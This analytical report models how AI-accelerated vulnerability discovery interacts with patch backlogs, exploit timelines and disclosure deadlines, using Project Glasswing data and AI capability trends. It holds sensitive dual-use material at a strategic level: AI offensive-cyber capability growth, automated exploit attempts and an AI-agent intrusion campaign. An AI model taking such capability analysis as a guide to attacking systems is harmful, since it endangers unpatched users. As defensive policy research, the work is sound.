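The model uses the share of all flaws that defenders have found, which none of these rates measures exactly. But if the rates are even roughly similar to that share, software in those years was well inside the rising half of the curve, where more searching by both sides helps attackers.

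### From sparse to dense sampling

One security researcher argued in 2026 that AI is about to make attackers and defenders more likely to find the same flaws. The argument is about how thoroughly people search the code, not how many flaws it contains. When searching depended on scarce labour, each side examined a small part of a vast amount of code, and they rarely found the same flaw. Fuzzing did not change this much, because people had to set up the fuzzer for each program, and much important software got little coverage. A language model needs far less preparation, so defenders can run it over nearly everything. If they eventually find every flaw, attackers will have no zero-days left.

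This researcher's best guess is that Mythos Preview and earlier methods together have found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed. The researcher reasons that severe flaws are often easy to spot once somebody reads the right code, and that nobody had searched most of these programs before. If the guess is right, the remaining severe flaws number only 25–43% of those already found, so no later model could find as many old ones in the same programs.

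Even then, an attacker with equal reach would have between 16 and 21 zero-days for every hundred flaws, not much below the peak of 25. The estimate covers only code that somebody has reviewed.

The opposing view is that each generation of AI models uncovers a new layer of flaws, so N depends on the searcher as well as the code. For example, a program might have 100 shallow flaws, each of which either side finds 90% of the time, and 400 deeper ones that no current tool can find. An attacker as capable as the defender expects nine zero-days. If both sides then get a better AI model that finds each deep flaw 10% of the time, the deep flaws add 36 zero-days, bringing the total to 45, even though the shallow layer is nearly exhausted. If later models raise that chance to 50%, the deep flaws alone will supply 100 zero-days, and this number will fall only as the chance rises further.

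OpenAI's two searches of the Linux kernel fit the layered view better, because the newer model found far more flaws in October than the extra money alone would explain. Neither search used Mythos Preview, so they do not test the 70–80% estimate directly, but they make it hard to believe that the July search had found nearly all of the kernel's flaws. The researcher behind the estimate accepts that both views are reasonable. Likely exceptions to the rule that severe flaws are shallow include errors that depend on precise timing, using memory after a program has released it, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. The first two can arise in many places in an operating system kernel. The estimate seems more plausible for smaller programs that nobody had examined before.

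### Eleven reports of one flaw

Defenders gain more from dense sampling if their models find the same flaws as attackers' models. Ablon and Bogart noted in 2017 that researchers who all used the same techniques could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. People who search for flaws with the same few models are doing something close to that.

In late April 2026 a bug hunter reported a critical flaw in a company's website that let customers mark an order as paid without paying. The company replied that it had known since March and that this was the eleventh report, so eleven people had found the flaw in about six weeks. Someone who sorts incoming reports described a wider pattern, in which one person finds a flaw with a language model and many reports of the same underlying mistake arrive within days, worded slightly differently. Google has also received more duplicate reports,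 which is weaker evidence of the same trend.

A single case proves little, partly because people are more likely to write about a flaw with eleven finders than about one with a single finder. Herr and colleagues also found a flaw with 11 duplicates well before language models could do this work, though it had the most duplicates of the more than 2,600 flaws in their data.

Still, the case shows how risky a long embargo can be for a flaw this easy to find. Ten further reports in six weeks is about one every four days. Nobody knows the ratio of criminal to honest finders, because criminals don't report what they find. But if there were only one criminal finder for every hundred honest ones, then at that rate the chance of a criminal finding the flaw would be about 19% during a 90-day embargo and less than 2% during a one-week embargo.

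Duplicates among honest hunters are also weak evidence about an attacker who is trying to find different flaws. An attacker can steer agents towards particular files, as Carlini and colleagues did, and choose files that defenders have probably neglected. An attacker whose model is better than the defenders' can also find flaws that they can't.

### What overlap does to a stockpile

A high overlap shortens the useful life of an exploit. Gloudemans, in *Another possible cyberequilibrium?* (Marginal Revolution, April 2026), speculates that this could make hacking less worthwhile even as exploits become easier to find. The best time to use an exploit is often later than the day somebody finds it. A government that wants to disable an enemy's power grid in a war may have to wait years, and the exploit is of little use if defenders fix the flaw first.

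Ablon and Bogart found that their data fitted a constant yearly risk of an exploit becoming public, with an average life of 6.9 years. By a rough calculation, this gives an exploit a 75% chance of staying secret for two years. If the average life fell to six months, the chance would be under 2%. An attacker would then need about 55 exploits today to expect one to still work after two years, compared with about 1.3 at the longer average life.

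But cheaper exploits can make up for shorter lives. In this example, the cost per exploit would have to fall about fortyfold to keep the stockpile's cost unchanged. A fall that large is within the range of differences between what contests have paid for Linux exploits and what OpenAI's system spent on each. An attacker could also stop stockpiling and search for a new exploit when it needs one.

Shortening the useful life of exploits matters least to criminals who can profit immediately. Gloudemans sets ransomware and data theft aside as fairly minor concerns, but criminals can carry out those attacks without waiting for the right moment. Someone with an exploit that may be worthless next month has a reason to use it now, on as many victims as possible. Shorter useful lives could therefore mean fewer exploits held in reserve for a war and more attacks in the meantime.

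This all assumes that exploits stop working when defenders discover the flaws. Ablon and Bogart counted an exploit's life as over when its flaw became public, but the exploit would still have worked on any unpatched machine. In the two-searcher model with efforts of 90, the attacker and the defender each find 90 of the 100 flaws, and about 81 of these are the same. If users get fixes immediately, the attacker has about nine usable flaws left. If fixes take months, the attacker can use all 90 in the meantime, and the 81 that the defender also found are the ones other searchers are most likely to find too.

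## How discovery overloads repair

AI has sped up some of the steps between finding a flaw and installing its fix much more than others. When reports arrive faster than people can get them through the slowest step, known but unfixed flaws accumulate.

### The steps that still wait for people

Repair starts with validation, in which somebody reproduces the reported flaw to confirm that it is real. AI agents can do part of this, but Anthropic (2026) says human review limits how many of its findings reach the software's maintainers, and it has engaged six outside security firms to help. Results from Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, show why this review is hard to skip. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Cloudflare's team considered Mythos Preview's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. But Cloudflare also warned that many findings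 were false and needed human review, especially in C and C++ code, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

The next step is triage, which means deciding how urgent a confirmed flaw is and who should fix it. AI models are poor at judging urgency. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared ratings of the same flaws and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. When a model rates so many flaws as urgent, its ratings are little help in choosing which to fix first. Telling the model what a project is supposed to withstand seems to help. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, scans based on a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less, and maintainers could set aside findings outside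 that threat model.

AI has probably helped most with writing the patch. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, each report includes a candidate patch where the company's tools can produce one. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for companies, also suggests fixes, but a person must review and approve each one, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In May, high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 reported by then, so the average leaves out flaws that take longer to patch.

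The vendor then tests and releases the fix, and users have to install it. A vendor that fixes flaws faster therefore gives its customers more work. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and each customer had to decide how much testing the patches needed. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends starting with the US government's list of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, then ranking the rest by EPSS, a daily estimate of the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw within 30 days.

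### A queue with a limited repair rate

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models repair as a queue. A system contains a latent pool of U flaws that nobody has found. Before AI, searchers find a fraction λ of the pool each week, and AI multiplies that fraction by *k*. If a fraction θ of the findings are worth acting on, new work arrives at the rate

*a* = θ·*k*·λ·U

Maintainers can fix at most μ flaws a week, so the backlog grows whenever *a* is larger than μ. For a pool of a given size, this happens once *k* passes the critical acceleration factor:

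*k*_crit = μ/(θ·λ·U)

Suppose a program has 400 latent flaws, all worth fixing. Before AI, searchers find 1% of the remaining flaws each week, and maintainers can fix ten a week. Only four flaws arrive each week at first, so maintainers keep up, and the critical factor is 10/(0.01 × 400) = 2.5. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, flaws start arriving at 40 a week. The rate falls as fewer flaws remain to be found, to 40e^(−0.1*t*) a week after *t* weeks, and it drops to ten a week in week 14. By then searchers have found 300 flaws and maintainers have fixed about 139, which leaves a backlog of about 161. The backlog clears around week 39.

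| Acceleration of discovery | Largest backlog | Week of the largest backlog | Week the backlog clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | None | – | – |
| 5 times | 61 | 14 | 32 |
| 10 times | 161 | 14 | 39 |
| 100 times | 353 | 4 | 40 |

Making discovery a hundred times faster instead of ten times faster barely changes when the repairs end, because fixing 400 flaws at ten a week takes 40 weeks however fast discovery is. But it leaves most of the flaws waiting months to be fixed after they are found.

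This doesn't necessarily leave users worse off. In week 14 the program has about 261 unfixed flaws, known and unknown, compared with about 348 without AI. The danger comes from the 161 flaws in the backlog, because an attacker with similar tools has probably found many of them too. A long backlog is less alarming when only defenders have the tools.

If maintainers fix flaws in order of arrival, a flaw reported when the queue is longest waits 16 weeks, which is longer than the usual 90-day disclosure deadline. Anthropic will give maintainers only 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws reported from January 2027, and 45 days for the rest, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). At ten fixes a week, maintainers overrun a 30-day deadline when the queue exceeds about 43 flaws, and a 90-day deadline when it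 exceeds about 129. They can fix the worst flaws before publication by taking those first, but only if they can tell which ones they are.

Some serious flaws are still secret more than 90 days after Anthropic reported them. Anthropic is giving their maintainers another 30 days before it publishes the flaws. Under its new policy, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic will negotiate a timetable for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

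Overload also makes triage worse in Faghani's model. Let L be the number of arrivals divided by the number the team can triage. When L is above 1, the quality of triage is

Q = 1/(1 + γ(L − 1))

where γ measures how badly overload affects the team. If 40 flaws arrive in a week when the team can triage 20, L is 2, and with γ at 1 the quality falls to one half. Faghani divides the exposure from waiting flaws by Q, so exposure doubles, because dangerous flaws get stuck behind minor ones. The formula is a simple assumption that Faghani did not fit to data. It is plausible that tired, overloaded teams choose badly, but nobody knows whether the effect is this large.

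A backlog of unfixed flaws can become more dangerous without getting longer. Faghani counts a flaw as exposed only from the time a reliable exploit exists until the fix is in place. If the fix takes 60 days and the exploit takes 22, users are exposed for 38 days. An attacker who writes the exploit ten times faster extends the exposure to about 58 days. Faghani also links backlogs to the spread of intrusions between connected systems, with a threshold for spread that falls as backlogs grow.

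### New code refills the pool

The example above ends because it assumes nobody adds new flaws. Suppose developers add four a week. Before AI, the pool stays at 400 because searchers also find four a week, or 1% of it. If AI makes searching ten times faster, the pool shrinks towards 40, where finding 10% a week again means finding four. The backlog now peaks at about 193 in week 18 and takes about 60 weeks to clear. After that, four newly found flaws a week still need repair for as long as developers keep writing code in the same way.

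In the long run, faster discovery adds nothing to the maintainers' weekly work, because searchers can't keep finding flaws faster than developers create them. Maintainers can keep up if their repair capacity exceeds the rate at which new flaws appear. If AI helped developers write code three times as fast with as many flaws per line as before, 12 new flaws would appear each week. If maintainers fixed ten a week, the backlog would eventually grow by two a week. They would have fallen behind without faster discovery too, but only after more than two and a half years, when the pool of undiscovered flaws had grown large enough.

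### Project Glasswing's figures

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. The partners used Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release, on their own code, while Anthropic scanned open-source projects itself. Only the open-source work has a public record. The partners' total of 129,000 verified flaws comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, as CNA notes, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

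Anthropic's headline figures in May covered mostly high- and critical-severity flaws, so they don't compare directly with its later totals. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the May figures for all severities:

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
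| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model produces, before anyone triages it. Some flaws were reported without being confirmed first. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws had gone straight to maintainers without an outside check, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Meanwhile, Anthropic and its partner firms had confirmed many other flaws that they hadn't found time to report. A flaw counts as fixed once the maintainers have released a patch, even if users haven't installed it.

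Between the two dates, the number of flaws reported to maintainers grew by about 149 a week, while the number fixed grew by about 23. The number of reported but unfixed flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 a week, fixing all of them would take nearly four years. That overstates the problem, since some reports are wrong, some describe flaws that maintainers have good reason to leave alone, and many are recent.

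In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Most reports were still well inside the 90-day window, some maintainers patched flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down. The window no longer explains much, because by November all 1,596 reports sent before the May update were more than five months old. Even if all 629 fixes had gone to those reports, only about four in ten would have been fixed, or somewhat more if many of the reports were duplicates.

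Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not document. Anthropic does publish a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Once the details are public, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. This protects well against later changes to the record, but it doesn't help outsiders judge a finding that is still secret.

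### How many flaws have been fixed?

The most detailed criticism came on 9 November from Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates since then. He called this a staggering failure.

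The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. KIberblick notes that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. Garrity recorded the dashboard's total as 421 in September. By the dashboard's count, maintainers fixed about 208 more flaws in the two months for which he found 15 fixes, so repair had not stalled, though it was still far slower than reporting.

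Garrity also took the rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. But Anthropic counts a ledger entry as a duplicate when it describes the same flaw as another of the company's own findings, and the company says it found many such repeats before its November update. The 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for Garrity's claim.

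He has better grounds for doubting how much Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2% means for maintainers. The rate covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have checked, and it counts as successes both duplicates and real flaws that maintainers won't fix. By November, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had published his assessment of 34 of Anthropic's reports. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. The other nine were still waiting for a decision.

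Other maintainers have had better experiences. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation considers Anthropic's reports as good as reports from people, and sometimes better, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). He particularly values a working exploit, because an engineer can check it right away. Outside testers reviewed 97 findings rated high or critical across 48 projects and judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but duplicates and one invalid. The curl reports come from a single project, so they may be unusually bad, but a low error rate across many projects doesn't help a maintainer whose own reports are mostly wrong.

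Anthropic does not appear to have answered VulnCheck directly. It had already conceded part of the point in October, when it described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). To address this, it introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings without human review to maintainers who sign up. This removes Anthropic's bottleneck by leaving the checking to the maintainers. Unreviewed findings carry no 90-day deadline, so maintainers can work through them at their own pace.

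Maintainers can also change how they accept reports. Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made in public, because so many were arriving. The project no longer has to handle each of these flaws in secret, but attackers can read about them as soon as the maintainers can.

### The race to install a patch

Once a patch exists, the install lag becomes the main delay. Lohn and Jackson model the share of systems that have installed a patch *t* days after its release as

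1 − e^(−β*t*)

with β at 1/144, which means that half the systems have it after 100 days. They took this from a 2015 study by Antonio Nappa and colleagues, in which about half of the flaws reached that level within about 100 days. The model gives every unpatched system the same chance of being updated each day. In reality some systems update at once and others never do, so the real curve probably has a longer tail.

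They combine this with two other delays, for writing the patch and writing the exploit. A system is open to attack if it lacks the patch and an exploit exists. For a flaw published before its patch is ready, about 60% of systems are still unpatched on day 100, and the chance that somebody has written an exploit is about 62%. Multiplying these gives 37% of systems open to attack. The share peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. Changing one delay at a time shows which of them matter most:

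| What becomes faster | Share of systems open to attack on day 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% |
| Patches written instantly | 31% |
| Exploits written instantly | 60% |
| Both written instantly | 50% |
| Patches installed five times faster | 10% |
| Both written instantly, and patches installed five times faster | 3% |

If AI made writing exploits and patches instant, about a third more systems would be open to attack on day 100 than before. Attackers would gain more because exploits were slow to write, whereas most patches already arrived quickly. Installing patches five times faster would more than offset this increase. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the work, estimates that faster installation would lower the peak by about 25% if nothing else changed.

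These percentages assume that somebody writes an exploit for every flaw once writing one is instant, though attackers probably wouldn't write that many. They also apply only to the 22% of flaws published before a patch exists. For the other 78%, faster patch writing makes no difference in the model, because the model measures time from publication and the vendor has already written the patch in secret by then. In practice it still helps by shortening the embargo. Because attackers study patches, releasing one may start the race even when the vendor publishes no details.

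### What adds repair capacity

AI-written patches seem to help most where the people who receive them own the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a model less capable than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 flaws. That is about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week in Anthropic's open-source work. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Many companies may have taken part, and their flaws may have been easier to fix. But the gap is so large that a shortage of written patches is unlikely to be the main thing slowing open-source repairs.

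Checking findings carefully before reporting them saves maintainers time. KIberblick runs its own small AI search for flaws, checks every finding and gives maintainers evidence they can follow. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The checking limits how many flaws it can report, so a much larger programme would need many more people to work the same way.

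Paying maintainers would address the shortage of people more directly. In the example with 400 flaws, doubling capacity from 10 to 20 fixes a week cuts the largest backlog from 161 flaws to 61, and the queue clears after 16 weeks instead of 39. Faghani got a similar effect in a simulation of 260 connected systems with invented parameters. The average backlog was 0.33 flaws per system with doubled repair capacity, compared with 0.88 when only the connections between systems were weakened.

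Anthropic has committed $35 million in credits for open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). The credits pay for model use, which can speed up triage and patch writing, but they don't pay volunteers to review the results. Anthropic has also joined with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, to help maintainers process reports. Anthropic intends OSS Scanner for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so the most overstretched projects are the least likely to benefit.

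Automatic updates can shorten the longest delay in Lohn and Jackson's model. The main objection is that hurried patches break systems. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update contained threat-detection data rather than a patch, but it reached customers the way a hurried patch would. Some systems also can't go offline for frequent updates.

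Suppose that two weeks of testing lowers the chance of a serious outage from 1% to 0.1% per patch, and that an intrusion costs ten times as much as an outage. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of an intrusion through that flaw in those two weeks is below 0.09%. As attackers write exploits faster, more flaws exceed that threshold. But installing patches without testing also causes more outages as the number of patches grows. At these rates, a company that installs 100 untested patches a year can expect one outage, and one that installs 500 can expect five. It makes sense to install patches immediately for the flaws attackers are most likely to use, and to test the rest first. Vendors can limit the damage from a bad patch by sending it to a small share of machines first, though this leaves the others exposed a little longer.

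Another approach is to have fewer flaws to repair. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of the errors in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. In November, about two thirds of the flaws with public vulnerability records on Anthropic's dashboard were errors of this kind. That share may be inflated, because automatic searches can easily confirm memory errors. Rewriting a component in one of these languages removes such flaws without anyone having to find, report or triage each one, and it reduces the number of new ones.

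A rewrite leaves other mistakes possible, though. One of the most serious flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, and it let an attacker forge the certificates that identify a bank's website. The library left out a necessary check, a mistake programmers can make in any language. Rewriting a large program also takes years and introduces new flaws, and the people best placed to do it are often the maintainers already working through the reports.

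## When attack speed overtakes repair speed

A 60-day repair is fast enough if attackers need 240 days to exploit the flaw, but far too slow if they need a week. The crossing point is when the two times are equal, so its date depends on the gap between them today and how fast each is shrinking.

### Working out the date

Let E be the time attackers typically need to exploit a newly published flaw in one class of systems, and P the time owners typically need to get the fix installed, both counted from publication. Suppose E starts at E₀ and halves every *d* months, while P starts at P₀ and halves every *D* months. The number of months until they are equal is

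*t* = log₂(E₀/P₀) / (1/*d* − 1/*D*)

The numerator is the number of halvings attackers have to make up. The denominator is the number they gain on defenders each month.

In an invented example, E₀ is 240 days and P₀ is 60 days, so attackers start out four times slower than defenders and have two halvings to make up. If E halves every six months and P every 24 months, attackers gain 1/6 − 1/24 = 1/8 of a halving a month. They draw level after 16 months, when both times are about 38 days. The table keeps E₀ at 240 days and varies the other values.

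| Exploit time halves every | Repair time halves every | Repair time today | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 months | 60 days | In 16 months |
| 3.6 months | 24 months | 60 days | In about 8.5 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 30 days | In 24 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 60 days | In 24 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 60 days | Never |
| 6 months | 24 months | 480 days | 8 months ago |

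Halving the repair time once, from 60 days to 30, delays the point when attack speed overtakes repair speed by eight months when *d* is 6, but by only about four when *d* is 3.6. Defenders can avoid being overtaken only if their repair time keeps shrinking at least as fast as the exploit time.

Attack speed overtakes repair speed at different times for different systems. This happened long ago for systems that update slowly, as in the last row. On the first row's assumptions, a browser with a repair time of one day has more than five years left.

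Little changes on the day attack speed overtakes repair speed, because exploit and repair times vary from flaw to flaw. If both follow the simplest random pattern, in which an unfinished exploit or repair is equally likely to be finished on any day, the attacker finishes first on a given flaw with probability P/(P + E). In the first row, that chance is 20% today, 33% after eight months, 50% at the crossing point and 67% eight months later.

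### Attackers who attract more attackers

The formula counts only how long the first exploit takes, but a flaw that stays open may attract more and more attackers. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this growth. In the model, the defender discovers each flaw after a random delay and queues it for repair. Meanwhile, attackers find the flaw independently at a low rate, each active attacker attracts others, and each leaves after exploiting it once. The number of attackers therefore grows at the rate each one attracts others minus the rate each one leaves.

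The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if this growth rate is below both the defender's discovery rate and its effective patching rate, which is the repair capacity left over after keeping up with new flaws. In their main example, AI doubles the capability of both sides:

| Rate per unit of time | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each attacker attracts others | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Each attacker exploits the flaw and leaves | 0.25 | 0.25 |
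| **Attacker growth** | **0.15** | **0.55** |
| **Defender discovers a flaw** | **0.25** | **0.50** |
| Repair capacity | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| New flaws appear | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Effective patching** | **0.20** | **1.20** |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | Unbounded |

Before the change, attacker growth is below both defensive rates. Afterwards patching is more than fast enough, but attacker growth has overtaken discovery.

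Flaws close sooner after the change, lasting 2.8 units of time on average instead of 9. By the paper's formula, a flaw that lasts exactly the average time suffers about 1.4 exploits, compared with 6.7 before. The average number of exploits is nevertheless unbounded, because a few flaws stay open far longer. About one flaw in 13,000 is still open after 20 units, and by then attackers have exploited it about 40,000 times. About one in 280 million is still open after 40 units, by which time the count is 2.4 billion. The number of exploits grows faster than the share of flaws still open shrinks.

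Real attackers would run out of unpatched machines before reaching such numbers, and no vulnerability database lists anywhere near 280 million flaws. The infinite average is therefore an artefact of the mathematics, but the model still gives good reason to worry more about a few neglected flaws than about the typical one.

The example also depends on which rates AI speeds up. Cosandal and colleagues hold fixed the rate at which attackers finish and leave and the rate at which new flaws appear. If attackers also finished twice as fast, their growth rate would be 0.30 and the average would fall to about 6.6 exploits. If every rate doubled, including the rate of new flaws, the average would stay at 34, because the same events would happen twice as fast.

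A defender can also shift effort between discovery and repair. The paper proves that, for a fixed total of discovery rate and repair capacity, the defender does best when the discovery rate equals the effective patching rate. After the doubling, both rates would be 0.85, and the average would fall to about 3.8. Equal progress on both sides is therefore disastrous in this example only if the defender doesn't reallocate its effort. But the remedy here is to move effort from repair to discovery, and open-source maintainers currently have the opposite problem.

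The average stays bounded if attackers lose interest. In a second version of the model, each attacker's power to attract others starts at λ and fades at a rate β after the first attacker finds the flaw. The average then never exceeds e^(λ/β), however long the flaw stays open. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.1, values the paper uses in one test, the ceiling is about 148. The ceiling can still be high, since doubling λ squares it, to about 22,000.

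Whether interest fades matters more because real repair times have a longer tail than the model assumes. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, examined more than 4,000 flaws in open-source projects and found that very long repairs were much more common than a simple random process would produce. With such a tail, any lasting growth in attacker numbers, however slow, makes the average infinite. In their own model, which counts only the first successful exploit of each flaw, equal speed-ups can also raise the rate of successful exploits by more than the speed-up itself, because a longer queue gives attackers more targets and spreads the defenders' same capacity more thinly.

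### How long do attackers take?

To put a date on the crossing point, we would need exploit times measured the same way every year, but the existing figures measure different things. Ablon and Bogart's median of 22 days is how long skilled people worked on an exploit before language models could help. Mandiant's average of minus seven days measures when real attacks began relative to the patch.

A negative average can't serve as E, because a positive number stays positive however many times it is halved. The average is negative because it mixes zero-days with attacks on flaws that were already public. A falling average could mean that exploits take less time to write, or only that zero-days make up a larger share of the attacks.

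Recent data also make exploits look faster than they are. Suppose exploit times average 240 days, year after year. An analyst who looks at the past year's flaws on 31 December will see only the exploits that have already happened. These will have taken about 94 days on average, because many of the slower ones haven't happened yet. Comparing this incomplete year with older, complete ones will therefore show exploits getting faster even when they aren't.

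Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program, in which one attacker set hundreds of AI agents to work on recently published flaws. The agents took control of their first real target in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. Almost every organisation needs more than four hours to test and install a patch. The case shows what is possible, but it became known because it was so fast, so it is weak evidence of how quickly attackers exploit the typical flaw.

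### How fast the models are improving

Measurements of AI capability are more regular. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means the time a human expert would need, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. Its older, smaller set of tasks had given 165 days for the same period, so the choice of tasks alone changes the estimate considerably. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November.

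The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and Lyptus Research have made similar measurements for cyber tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Lyptus Research's results appear in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

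| Tasks | Trend | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Since 2023, estimated January 2026 | 4.3 months | METR |
| Mostly software | Estimated November 2026 | 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues |
| Cyber | Estimated November 2025 | 8 months | AISI |
| Cyber | Since late 2024, estimated February 2026 | 4.7 months | AISI |
| Offensive cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | The Decoder |
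| Offensive cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | The Decoder |

Every series has got faster. Leaving out any one model keeps AISI's 4.7-month figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above the trend, but by then AISI was running out of hard tasks. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

Token limits lower these numbers. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, and an attacker who can pay for the extra tokens can get it immediately.

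AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke through its hardest range in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. AISI had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Nobody was defending the network, and the models' usual safeguards were off.

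### From time horizons to exploit times

A time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can manage, not how long the model takes, so its doubling time of 3.6 months should not be used as *d* in the formula. If the horizon is 25 hours and an exploit would take an expert 200 hours, the exploit comes within reach after three doublings, or about 11 months. Until then the time to exploit may hardly change, and afterwards it could drop from weeks to hours. It would halve smoothly only when averaged over many exploits of varying difficulty.

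Attackers also need less reliability than these benchmarks require. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 90% chance of producing a working exploit in 45 attempts, and the attacker can check each attempt automatically. Maintainers can't release 45 patches to see which works. A model may therefore be useful for attack well before anyone can trust it with repair.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, and that extrapolating from them greatly overstates what AI does in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports at least part of this. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, while Kinniment and colleagues report up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

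I think Naam's point is right about repair but much weaker for exploits. Writing an exploit is close to a benchmark task, since a computer can check the result. Getting a fix reviewed, tested and installed in thousands of organisations is the kind of messy work where AI helps less. If so, the objection mostly means that *D* is longer than the benchmarks suggest, which is no reason to expect a later crossing point.

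### AI that speeds up AI research

The doubling times could shorten further if AI models help to build their successors. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which better models do more of the research, which speeds up progress and leads to even better models. The loop weakens if experiments need computing power that extra researchers, human or artificial, can't replace.

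There is now some evidence that the loop is running. METR spent more than two months examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, and rules out faster growth in computing power as the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up rules out the strictest views that computing power is a bottleneck, but not the view that it will become one later.

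In the example with a crossing point 16 months away, doubling the pace of attackers' progress cuts *d* from six months to three and brings the crossing forward to about seven months. If the pace of defenders' progress also doubles, cutting *D* from 24 months to 12, the crossing comes after eight months. Doubling both sides' pace therefore halves the time left, because attackers were already improving faster and so gain more.

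Further acceleration matters less over so short a period. If repair times stay fixed and attackers need two halvings, these take 12 months at six months each, or 10.8 months if the second takes 20% less time than the first.
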